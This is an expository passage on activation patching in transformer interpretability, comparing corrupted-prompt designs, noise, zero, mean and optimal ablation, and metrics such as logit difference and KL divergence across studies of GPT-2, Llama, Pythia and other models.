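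Keeping a prompt plausible can take more than one replacement. In one task in *Circuit Condensation*, the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject despite a distracting noun in between. An example pair would be "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet". Changing only "key" to "keys" would make both nouns plural and remove the conflict that makes the task difficult. The researchers also change the distracting noun, so that the correct verb changes but the conflict remains.

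*CircuitSteer* (2026) shows that a search can fail when the prompts do not match in format. The study looked for features rather than heads. Features are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. One task used multiple-choice questions to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the contrasting texts came from Wikipedia or the open web, the search failed completely because features related to sycophancy no longer stood out from those related to the multiple-choice format.

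Researchers often discard pairs in which the corruption barely changes the model's score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of letter counting, kept a pair only if the model preferred the correct answer on the clean prompt and the corruption lowered the logit difference by more than 0.5. The threshold avoids dividing by a tiny gap between the clean and corrupted scores, which could turn a trivial effect into a large percentage. It also rules out pairs like "John, Mary, John" and "Mary, John, John", where the corruption changes how the model reaches its answer but not the answer itself.

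The purpose determines how broad the change should be. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration because such changes help show what each component tracks. Narrow changes also suit denoising, since restoring one head can rarely recover performance when everything in the prompt is wrong. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. The researcher then corrupts all the components outside the circuit and checks that the model still performs the task.

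A test that changes only S2 is too lenient. It would pass a proposed IOI circuit that leaves out the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11, because corrupting these heads would have no effect just after S1, where the model needs them. Replacing the names with three unrelated ones could reveal the omission.

Patching from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses entirely different tokens can also help establish what a patch transfers. Wessel used this control in the study of ABA and ABB patterns. If the patched activations still produced the right answer, their effect had to come from something independent of the particular tokens. Wessel attributed an effect to the circuit only if patching from the matching prompt beat both this control and patches to randomly chosen heads.

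### Numbers, code and worked examples

In the year task, the starting year is the obvious token to change, but the choice of replacement also matters. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and changed the last two digits of the starting year to "01". A component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, including many that are wrong for the clean prompt. Replacing 32 with 50 would work much less well because every year after 50 is also after 32, so the component could respond to the new number and still favour only correct answers.

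The effect of "01" therefore depends on the original year. It makes nearly every wrong ending look acceptable for a war that began in 1798, but only one, 02, for a war that began in 1702. Hanna and colleagues used 490 prompts for their search, five for each starting year, so neither extreme dominated the average. They also excluded years that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps as one token, such as 1700, because the model would never naturally produce them as two tokens.

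Path patching with these prompts showed that the last four MLPs do most of the comparison, and that seven attention heads, including 9.1, 8.11, 7.10 and 6.9, supply them with the starting year. Zhang and Nanda later found those four heads by ordinary denoising with the same replacement. Both experiments changed only the last two digits of the starting year, so neither could find heads that detect the century or detect that the sentence describes a span of time.

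Changing one token can also reveal successive steps of a computation if the researcher patches each position separately. Zhang and Nanda did this in a four-layer model that completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next argument. They replaced that argument's name in the function's definition. When they measured the effect by logit difference, three first-layer heads stood out at the changed name and four later heads at the end of the prompt. Earlier work had also identified two of the later heads, 3.0 and 3.6, as the ones that move the name to the output.

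In many tasks, the crucial information is spread across several words. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can infer that it should give opposites only from how the words are paired. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) corrupted such prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output at the last token with its average over intact prompts for the same task, and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer. This is again denoising, but with an average instead of a single clean activation.

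Averaged over all tasks, the scores were highest for a few heads in the early and middle layers of GPT-J. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the top 10 of its 448 heads for a task and called the result a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream raised accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8% over six tasks. It also raised accuracy on prompts with no examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, which shows that information about the task passes through these heads.

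The starting figure of 39.1% also shows how much the shuffling leaves intact. A list of countries followed by the wrong capitals still suggests that the answer should be a capital. Heads that convey only what kind of answer is expected have little to restore, so they would tend to score low even if the model needs them.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads with the same shuffled answers over 37 tasks. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) instead keeps the answers and replaces the inputs, giving examples such as "house → cold, eagle → small". Both methods break the relation between input and answer, but replacing the inputs also removes information about what kind of input to expect.

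A prompt can also state the task in an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares the heads that help when the instruction is corrupted with those that help when the examples are corrupted. The two lists of the 20 highest-scoring heads shared seven heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The clean prompts also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the corruption, but it does show that a ranking based on examples is a poor guide to the heads that process an instruction for the same task.

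The choice of replacement text mattered much less when Davidson and colleagues corrupted the instruction. The top heads hardly changed whether they used meaningless token sequences, passages from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks, all about as probable to the model as the original. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a similar result for ESM-3, a model trained on proteins, which can recognise repeated stretches of amino acids. The choice among four ways of disrupting the repeats affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism. In both cases, the alternatives removed much the same information, whereas the IOI corruptions remove different information and produce different lists of heads.

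### One task, several corruptions

Recent studies use this sensitivity to divide a task into parts. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, gave models a set of facts and rules and asked them to derive a conclusion step by step. At each step, the model must choose which known facts to use, decide when it has enough of them, and pick a rule. Worked examples in the prompt show the order in which to explore the possibilities. Nguyen and colleagues made a separate corruption for each kind of information:

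| What they changed | Decision they measured |
|---|---|
| A fact that the reasoning uses | Which fact to use next |
| The conditions of two rules | Whether to add another fact or stop |
| The condition of one rule | Which rule to apply |
| The order of exploration in the worked examples | Which fact to use next |

They restored each head's clean output at two places. Restoring it at the changed tokens identified heads that read the information, and restoring it just before the decision identified heads that use the information. Each corruption therefore gave two rankings. In all four models they tested, the heads that read the information tended to be in earlier layers than the heads that use it.

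The sets of heads overlapped. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 ranked highly for reading facts, rules and the conditions of rules, and 17.24 took part in several decisions. If only one corruption had been used, any of these heads might have seemed to have a single function. The strongest head for choosing a rule raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on its own.

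As a check, Nguyen and colleagues set the outputs of the top heads for facts, rules and rule conditions to zero. These made up about 3% of all heads, and without them the models got almost no reasoning steps right. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads hurt performance far less. This is good evidence that the top heads matter for the task as a whole, but the evidence for their separate roles is weaker. The test measured overall accuracy, so a label such as "reads facts" still rests mainly on which tokens the researchers changed.

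Trying several corruptions can also fail to reveal any specialised heads. Datta and colleagues asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word, then changed the word, the letter or both. For instance, they replaced a question about the number of a's in "apple" with one about the number of a's in "ada" or the number of p's in "apple". They mapped the head scores separately for each corruption. They found no head with an interpretable attention pattern that specialised in carrying information from the word or letter to the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoring the clean output of head 32.4, in the final layer, consistently made the answer worse.

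The corruptions may have missed relevant heads, or there may have been few to find. The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Requiring the model to prefer the correct answer on the clean prompt does not solve this, since a model that always answers "1" meets the requirement whenever the correct answer is 1. Datta and colleagues could still read the correct count from the models' internal activations with a simple classifier, at over 80% accuracy in most layers. The models therefore had the information but mostly failed to use it, and patching can only find heads that affect the output.

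## Replacement tokens compared with noise, zeros and averages

Most of the corrupted prompts described so far are ordinary text, but researchers can also remove information from a head in other ways. They can keep the words and add random noise to a token's embedding, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. They can also skip the corrupted prompt and overwrite the head's output with zeros, an average, or a constant found by optimisation. The choice affects the scores because each replacement removes different information, and some also give later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

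### The value that replaces the head's output

As before, M(x) is the head's output on the clean prompt x, and Y(x, m) is the metric after the researcher sets that output to m. Every method below measures the drop Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, m), and the methods differ only in their choice of m.

| Method | Value of m | What the head loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement tokens | M(x′), where x′ is the prompt with changed tokens | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share |
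| Gaussian noise | M(x̃), where x̃ is the clean prompt with noise added to the embeddings of chosen tokens | Most information about which tokens these were | The other tokens and all positions |
| Zeros | 0 | Everything it writes | Nothing |
| Average | The mean of M over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies within the set | Whatever is constant across the set |
| Optimal constant | a*, the constant that does the least damage | Whatever varies between prompts | A fixed value that suits the later layers |

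The first two methods also work for denoising, because each produces a complete corrupted run in which a researcher can restore one clean output. The other three replace only a single output, so they don't provide a fully corrupted run in which to restore a clean one.

For Gaussian noise, Zhang and Nanda follow the rule from causal tracing:

noised embedding = embedding + ε, where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ

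The noise has a standard deviation of 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the token embeddings in the dataset. Because variances of independent quantities add, noised embeddings spread about √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times as widely as real ones, and the original token accounts for only a tenth of the variance. The factor of three is a convention, and Méloux and colleagues find that discovered circuits differ when several settings of the method vary at once.

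Averaging removes different information depending on which sentences are used. Averaging a head's output over many IOI sentences with random names obscures which names appear, but all of those sentences repeat a name, so a signal that some name has occurred before would remain. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes that signal too.

These methods can change a head's output by very different amounts. Suppose a head writes a single number, 11 when the answer is the second name in the sentence and 9 when it is the first. On a prompt where the head writes 11, patching in its output from a prompt with the opposite answer changes the number by 2. Replacing it with the average, 10, changes it by 1, and replacing it with zero changes it by 11. The later layers have only received 9 or 11 from this head, so their response to 0 may have little to do with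 the order of the names. But if they depend on the constant part of the output, 10, for some other purpose, only replacing it with zero will reveal that.

### Different heads under noise

Zhang and Nanda also corrupted S2 by adding noise to its embedding instead of replacing it with the IO name. They again averaged over 500 IOI prompts and used the cutoff of two standard deviations to detect heads. The table gives the number of heads they detected in each of the main classes, using three metrics. One metric, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from those on the clean prompt.

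| Metric | Corruption of S2 | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate token heads (of 2) | S-inhibition heads (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction heads (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Replacement | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | Replacement | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | Noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| KL divergence | Replacement | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
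| KL divergence | Noise | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Noise and replacement produce different lists of detected heads under every metric, the result Zhang and Nanda emphasise. By logit difference, however, the lists differ by only one head, the duplicate token head 3.0, which noise detects and replacement does not. Under the other two metrics, replacement detects the S-inhibition head 8.10 and the name mover 9.9, which noise misses. A fixed cutoff can also exaggerate a difference, since a small change in a head's score can move it onto or off the list.

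The choice of tokens to corrupt also affects how noise and replacement compare. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO instead of S2, the two methods detected the same heads by logit difference, and also by KL divergence.

Head 0.10, the weaker duplicate token head, normally helps with the task, but in the noise experiment it scored as harmful on both probability and KL divergence. Its logit difference score was also negative, though closer to zero. This never happened with replacement tokens.

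Zhang and Nanda found that head 0.10's usual attention from S2 to S1 largely disappears under noise. Because the head is in the first layer, it reads the noised embedding directly. That explains why 0.10 stops working in the noised run, but it does not fully explain the negative score, because the patch restores the head's clean output. Possibly the later layers cannot use a clean signal about S2 when it arrives together with a noised embedding of the same token.

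Noise also gave messier results on the year task. Over 300 prompts scored by logit difference, ten heads were detected with at least one of the two corruptions, but only three with both. With noise, head 6.1 appeared harmful by logit difference but helpful by the other two metrics. Only heads 7.10 and 9.1 were detected under every combination of corruption and metric, and Hanna and colleagues had found both by path patching.

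In the small model that completes Python documentation, Zhang and Nanda used logit difference to score heads at the end of the prompt, and detected seven helpful heads and four harmful ones with noise but only four heads with replacement tokens. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, which move the answer to the output, appeared in every list, and were the only two heads detected with either corruption when the score was probability. In these two tasks, the heads detected with both corruptions also have the best independent support.

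Noise can produce stronger or weaker peaks than replacement tokens, depending on the task, so researchers cannot correct noise-based scores by scaling them down. Zhang and Nanda repeated the causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement tokens, and the clear peak that noise produced near layer 16 was barely visible with replacement. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise to them. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

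### Does noise break the mechanism?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise removes the information in S2 and also disrupts the heads that would use it. They tested this on the name movers, which give the IO name an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. When S2 is replaced with the IO name, the attention pattern stays the same except that the two names swap roles, as they should, because the right answer has changed. Under noise, the name movers split their attention, giving 0.26 to IO and 0.21 to S1.

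This division is weak evidence on its own. If S2 is unreadable, the input no longer shows which of the two names is repeated, and a fully working circuit might well split its attention between them.

The second, more informative test restored the clean output of the S-inhibition heads. These heads steer the name movers' attention away from the incorrect name, so restoring their output should repair that attention if nothing else is disrupting it. With replacement tokens, the attention returned nearly to normal, consistent with the normalised recovery of 1.04. With noise, recovery was only 0.49 and the attention stayed disturbed. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise reaches the name movers by other routes, which the S-inhibition heads cannot correct.

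However, the comparison changes two things at once. Replacing S2 with the IO name produces ordinary text and reverses the answer, while noise produces an unnatural input and leaves no clear answer. Putting a third name at S2 would help separate the two explanations, because the prompt would be ordinary text with no clear answer. If restoring the S-inhibition heads worked with that prompt, the unnatural input would be the more likely cause of the failure under noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

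### Activations the model never meets

The suspicion about noise applies more generally. Training adjusts a model's weights to give sensible results on the activations that real text produces, but does not constrain what they do with other activations, which researchers call out of distribution. If corrupting the input produces such activations, performance may drop because the model cannot handle a strange input, which would reveal little about what the head contributes to the task.

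Zhang and Nanda point out that the objection also applies to zeros and averages. In the invented example, the head never outputs 10, the average of 9 and 11. Real outputs have many dimensions, and their average can be far from anything the head outputs on a single prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from a replacement into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the prompt that the head carried, and it is what an importance score should measure. Spoofing is the damage caused by what the replacement adds. The replacement may cause later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the other heads' outputs and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

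Replacement tokens do not avoid spoofing altogether. Zhang and Nanda recommend them because both prompts are ordinary text, so the model's activations on each are ordinary too. But the patched run combines activations from both prompts. If S2 is "John" in the residual stream and one head's output comes from a sentence in which S2 was "Mary", the later layers receive conflicting information about that token. Li and Janson argue that using prompts that share most of their tokens reduces such conflicts, and they consider this the main reason the method is popular.

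Good replacement tokens are not always available. A researcher may find no similar word of the same token length, or no word that plays a comparable role. Li and Janson add that researchers have to design new replacements for each task, and that a suitable pair of prompts may not exist for broad behaviours. Zeros, averages and noise work on any text. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback when good replacement tokens are unavailable. They think noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but they do not claim that the published results from noise are illusory.

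They tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters and only the denoising direction. Still, Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend patching from a changed prompt over ablation in most situations.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson propose a way to reduce spoofing without designing a second prompt. They ask how well the model could have performed without the component, and take the best achievable result as the answer. This leads to optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with one constant for all prompts:

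a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the head's output set to a, intact model)

L is a loss that grows as the altered model's predictions move away from the intact model's. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the head's average output and improve it by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks.

No replacement that ignores the prompt, such as zeros, averages or outputs from a randomly drawn prompt, can do less damage than the constant a*. Let g(a) be the average loss over the task when the head's output is always a. By definition, a* minimizes g. Using another constant a gives a loss of g(a), and drawing the replacement at random gives a weighted average of g over the values drawn, so neither loss can be lower than g(a*). All these replacements remove all the head's information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute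 any damage beyond that minimum to spoofing.

This argument does not apply to noise or replacement tokens. With either, the corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one, so the new output still depends on the clean prompt and may carry useful information.

Li and Janson scored the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on IOI with six methods. The replacement-token method swapped the names for unrelated ones. The middle column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the one from replacement tokens, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column gives the damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage from that row's method, for the median component.

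| Replacement | Rank correlation with replacement tokens | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output from a random IOI prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over prompts with unrelated names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Replacement tokens | 1 | 88.9% |

At the median component, zeros did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, so by Li and Janson's reasoning nearly nine tenths of the apparent importance came from spoofing. Zeros also change the ranking of components considerably, since their scores correlate at 0.59 with those from the optimal constant. Averages do much better and are almost as easy to compute.

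The correlations use replacement tokens as the standard, with one particular choice of tokens. Corrupting S2 alone would have given a different reference ranking. Li and Janson argue that the optimal constant may be the better measure even where good replacement tokens exist, because replacement tokens also cause some spoofing.

In optimal ablation, the loss measures distance from the intact model's predictions, so a head that suppresses the right answer counts as important in the same way as one that promotes it. A head that writes the same output on every prompt of the task scores zero, because the best constant is that output. The best constant also depends on which other components are intact, so researchers who remove heads in combination have to optimise again for each combination. Li and Janson found this impractical for search procedures that test many candidate circuits. *Transformer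 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes circuit faithfulness scores as highly sensitive to the choice of ablation.

### Two models in which patching and ablation disagree

Recent studies outside language modelling have compared the two kinds of score. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that receives table rows of numbers with their correct answers and predicts the answer for a new row. The version they studied has 18 layers, and they scored the three heads in each layer that compare the columns of a row. In one experiment, each row held three random numbers a, b and c, and the answer was a·b + c.

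Gupta and colleagues measured patching scores by shifting the input values, then restoring single heads to their clean outputs. They measured ablation effects by removing one head at a time from the clean run. The table gives the strongest layer for each head number, with effects in standard deviations (σ).

| Head number | Strongest under patching | Strongest under ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228σ, layer 13 | 0.015σ, layer 13 |
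| 1 | 0.196σ, layer 12 | 0.016σ, layer 12 |
| 2 | 0.228σ, layer 6 | 0.076σ, layer 0 |

The three heads look about equally important under patching. Under ablation, head 2 has an effect about five times as large as any other head's, and it is in the first layer instead of the seventh. Gupta and colleagues describe this as one head whose role differs between layers, but heads that share a number in different layers are separate units. In layer.head notation, patching identified 6.2 and ablation identified 0.2.

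Gupta and colleagues' interpretation is that the model depends on head 0.2, but restoring that head's clean output cannot repair a run in which the rest of the input is still shifted. This is plausible, especially for a first-layer head. The experiment cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the replacement value, because the direction of the patch changed as well. Inserting the outputs from the shifted table into the clean run would have changed only the value used in the ablation. Gupta and colleagues also do not specify what they put in place of an ablated head's output.

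In a second task, where the answer was the square of the sum of 50 random numbers, random corruption failed for a reason unrelated to strange activations. Replacing 25 of the numbers with new random values changed individual answers, but the changes cancelled out, so the average prediction moved by only about 0.05. Some heads appeared to recover large percentages of this tiny gap, but these peaks moved when Gupta and colleagues changed the random seed. Adding 3 to ten of the numbers instead moved the average prediction by 1.81, which left a larger gap for the patches to restore.

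The other comparison has the same problem of a small gap. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer with 16 heads to recognise jets, the sprays of particles from a collider, that come from top quarks. Setting head 0.1 to zero lowered the logit difference by 1.49, and setting head 1.3 to zero lowered it by 1.47. Rai and Ganguly then corrupted jets by replacing their particles with those of other jets, and restored the same heads. The normalised recovery was +4.25 for head 0.1 and −2.48 for head 1.3, so head 0.1 now seemed to be the main source of the signal and head 1.3 seemed to do harm.

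These numbers are smaller in the original units. The clean and corrupted runs differed by only −0.068 in average logit difference, so a recovery of +4.25 is a change of about −0.29 and a recovery of −2.48 is a change of about +0.17. Both changes are small compared with the drops from zero ablation, although Rai and Ganguly measured those drops on top-quark jets only. The opposite signs are better supported than the sizes, because they reappeared when Rai and Ganguly exchanged whole jets instead of their particles. They could not include Gaussian noise in the comparison, because neither of the two versions they tried was compatible with the recovery score.

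## Measuring the drop in performance

A head's score also depends on the metric, the formula that turns the model's output into a measure of performance. Two metrics applied to the same patched runs can rank the heads differently, and can even disagree about whether a head helps or hurts. These are the five in common use, with "Mary" as the correct answer and "John" as the wrong one:

| Metric | Definition | What it does to a head's score |
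|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which the correct answer comes out on top | Counts a head only where the patch changes the model's answer |
| Probability | P(Mary) | Depends heavily on how probable the answer was before the patch |
| Log probability | log P(Mary) | Follows the logit while the answer is improbable, then levels off |
| Logit difference | logit(Mary) − logit(John) | Counts only changes that separate the two answers |
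| KL divergence | Sum over all tokens t of P_clean(t) · log[P_clean(t) / P(t)] | Counts any change in the predictions, relevant or not |

The first four metrics measure performance, so the drop is the clean value minus the patched one. KL divergence is zero on the clean run and rises as the patch moves the output further from the clean output. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda subtract the patched run's divergence from the corrupted run's.

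Accuracy is the easiest metric to understand but the least useful for scoring single heads, because it changes only when the model's answer does. Suppose the model prefers "Mary" by 3.5 logits and two heads each contribute 2 logits to that lead. Corrupting either head leaves "Mary" ahead, so both score zero, although corrupting them together would reverse the answer. On a prompt where the lead is only 0.1, a head that contributes 0.2 gets as much credit as one that contributes 2. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics for exploration. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise argues that on IOI the logit difference reflects a patch's success better than the share of answers it flips does.

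### Why logit difference suits a residual stream

The model computes each logit by multiplying the final residual stream by that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Leaving aside constant terms,

logit difference = (u_Mary − u_John) · x / s

where x is the final residual stream, u_Mary and u_John are the two tokens' vectors, and s is the factor by which the model rescales x. Since x is a sum of outputs, each head contributes its own term, (u_Mary − u_John) · (the head's output) / s. These direct contributions add up exactly while s is fixed, but an ordinary patch changes s a little and lets later layers respond.

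Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the advantage of logit difference over probability with a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. In an IOI sentence, it adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", whatever the other components contribute, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" would vary from prompt to prompt.

The subtraction also removes effects that the two answers share. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 50%, all names together have 60%, and a head adds 1 to the logit of every name. The probability of "Mary" rises to 67%, but the logit difference does not change. Zhang and Nanda use such a head to argue for using the logit difference.

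How well this control works depends on the choice of wrong answer. When there are several, researchers can average over them. In their study of letter counting, Datta and colleagues subtract the mean logit of the two most probable wrong counts. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct option with the mean of all the options, including the correct one. For the same k options, including the correct one in the mean doesn't change the ranking of heads, because it only multiplies the difference by (k − 1)/k.

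Summing logits is less safe than averaging them when the groups being compared differ in size. For the year task, Zhang and Nanda add up the logits of all the two-digit endings after the starting year and subtract the sum for those before it. If the war began in 1732, there are 67 later endings and 32 earlier ones, so a head that adds 1 to the logit of every two-digit ending raises the metric by 35 without favouring later years. The error cancels across prompts only if the starting years are evenly spread.

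### What two logits are worth in probability

Adding d to one token's logit, with all the others fixed, changes its probability from p to

p′ = p·eᵈ / (1 − p + p·eᵈ)

The table shows the result of adding 2 at different starting points.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log probability | Gain in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 | 1.99 | 2 |
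| 1% | 7% | 6 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 30% | 76% | 46 | 0.93 | 2 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 0.09 | 2 |

The same head looks about eight times as important at 30% as at 1% when its effect is measured by probability. Averages over many prompts therefore give most weight to prompts on which the model is undecided. Log probability behaves like the logit difference at the top of the table, but at the bottom a head's contribution almost disappears because the answer can hardly become more probable. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation. Log probability also rises when a head promotes every name, because it doesn't compare the answer with "John".

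The measured change in probability also depends on the direction of the patch, because the direction sets the starting probability. GPT-2 small gives the IO name an average probability of 48% on clean IOI prompts, and about 3% when the IO name replaces S2. Noising a head that contributes 2 logits would lower the probability from 48% to 11%, a drop of 37 points. Denoising the same head would raise it from 3% to 19%, a gain of 16 points.

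Zhang and Nanda found that the metric can also change where a computation seems to happen. In their causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, they compared the effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. With replacement tokens, the effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the effects were larger at the middle tokens when measured by logit difference. The idea that models retrieve facts at the subject's last token came from experiments that used noise and probability.

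Ratios of probabilities can distort scores even more. On arithmetic problems, Zhang and Nanda tested an earlier metric that divides the gain in the correct answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Replacing the numbers made that probability tiny, so dividing by it produced extremely sharp peaks. A gain of one percentage point scores 20 if the starting probability is 0.05%, but less than 0.1 if it is 13%.

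### Negative heads

Restoring a negative head's clean output in a corrupted run should make performance worse. Measured by probability, however, performance may have almost no room to get worse:

denoising score = P_patched(IO) − P_corrupted(IO) ≥ −P_corrupted(IO)

In the experiment that replaced S2 with the IO name, the corrupted probability averaged 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03. Head scores had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, and the detection cutoff was two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027. A negative head therefore had to remove at least nine tenths of the remaining probability to be detected. The negative name mover 11.10 removed nearly three quarters of it and scored −0.022, so it was missed, although it was detected when performance was measured by logit difference.

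A stronger corruption makes the problem worse. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the original IO name had a probability of just 0.0005. Using probability, they detected neither 11.10 nor the other negative name mover, 10.7, while the logit difference let them detect both. With noise on S2, the IO name's probability was 0.13, high enough to fall measurably, so they could detect both heads using probability too.

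With noising, the limit is at the upper end of the probability scale, because corrupting a negative head raises the probability of the correct answer, which cannot exceed 1. At 48%, the probability has plenty of room to rise, but if a model already gives the answer 98%, no negative head can score below −0.02. Researchers who use probability should therefore check the unpatched values before concluding that a model has no negative heads.

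KL divergence can still miss heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO, with either replacement tokens or noise, only logit difference revealed the two negative heads. A floor cannot explain why KL divergence missed them, because KL divergence keeps growing as the correct answer's probability approaches zero. The cutoff may be part of the reason, since the name movers had large effects in that experiment and a few large scores raise the standard deviation used to set the cutoff.

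In noising, KL divergence does not show whether a head is helpful or harmful, and neither does the loss in optimal ablation. If the correct answer has a probability of 48%, lowering its logit by 2 gives a divergence of 0.42, and raising it by 2 gives 0.44.

Negative heads also appear in tasks that don't involve names. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Wang used direct-path patching to sort the heads that respond to the examples into those that support the correct label and those that suppress it, then set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. With two possible answers, the models had started at only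 55% to 61%, so these heads were lowering the accuracy of models that could barely do the task.

In Pythia-410M on one task, removing the supporting heads lowered the logit difference by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. If Wang had measured only the combined effect, the heads could have looked irrelevant. In all six settings, the joint effect was within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects, which is good evidence that contributions to the logit difference roughly add up in practice.

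Sorting the same heads by absolute effect size found most of one type and missed nearly all of the other. For one family of rules, the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects in each model included 9 of the 14 suppressing heads but only 1 of the 27 supporting ones. For the other family, they included 16 of the 27 supporting heads but only 1 of the 13 suppressing ones.

A negative score describes a head's effect on one task, and the same head may help on another. In Pythia-410M, one group of heads suppressed the correct label but helped with antonyms. Zeroing the group lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56.

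### Where the logit difference misleads

The logit difference can improve just because a patch damaged the model and lowered the wrong answer's logit. The risk is greatest in denoising, where the model often strongly favours the wrong answer on the corrupted input. In noising, general damage pushes the logit difference from a positive value towards zero, which looks like evidence that the head was needed.

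In a hypothetical corrupted run, "John" has a probability of 70% and leads "Mary" by 3.5 logits. Each of three patches improves the logit difference by 2.

| Change in "Mary" logit | Change in "John" logit | P(Mary) after | P(John) after | P(all other tokens) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 14% | 62% | 25% |
| 0 | −2 | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| −1 | −3 | 2% | 11% | 87% |

All three patches get the same score, but they have different effects. The first restores support for the right answer. The second removes support for the wrong one, which could be a real part of the mechanism, as it is for heads that suppress repeated names. The third lowers support for both answers, and the model now mostly predicts something else.

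Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two answers separately, which distinguishes these cases. Raw logits need care because adding the same number to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. TransformerLens avoids this problem by default by shifting the logits so that their mean is zero. Log probabilities have a fixed scale, but they mix the effects on the two answers. In the second row, for example, the log probability of "Mary" rises by 0.93 although its logit has not changed.

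*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines heads that help a model abandon its original answer when the question contains a negation, and reports the changes in log probability for the original and alternative answers separately. Restoring part of the output of head 31.13 raised the log probability of the original answer by 0.129 and lowered that of the alternative by 0.028, so more than four fifths of the 0.157 change in the gap came from the original answer. The head's output also promoted words related to "black" rather than "Blue", the answer the model switched to. Both findings suggest that the head suppresses the old answer and that other components supply the new one. The combined change of 0.157 would not have shown this distinction.

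Measuring probabilities as well as logits also helps. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses both to study multiple-choice questions. Logits reveal components that push an answer below average, an effect that is hard to see in probabilities because softmax maps low logits to values near zero. Probabilities show whether a change is specific to the answers or affects the whole vocabulary, and they allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales. Datta and colleagues also use both metrics. They use the logit difference for patching, and the gap in probability between the model's actual answer and the correct one to describe how strongly the final output suppresses the correct answer.

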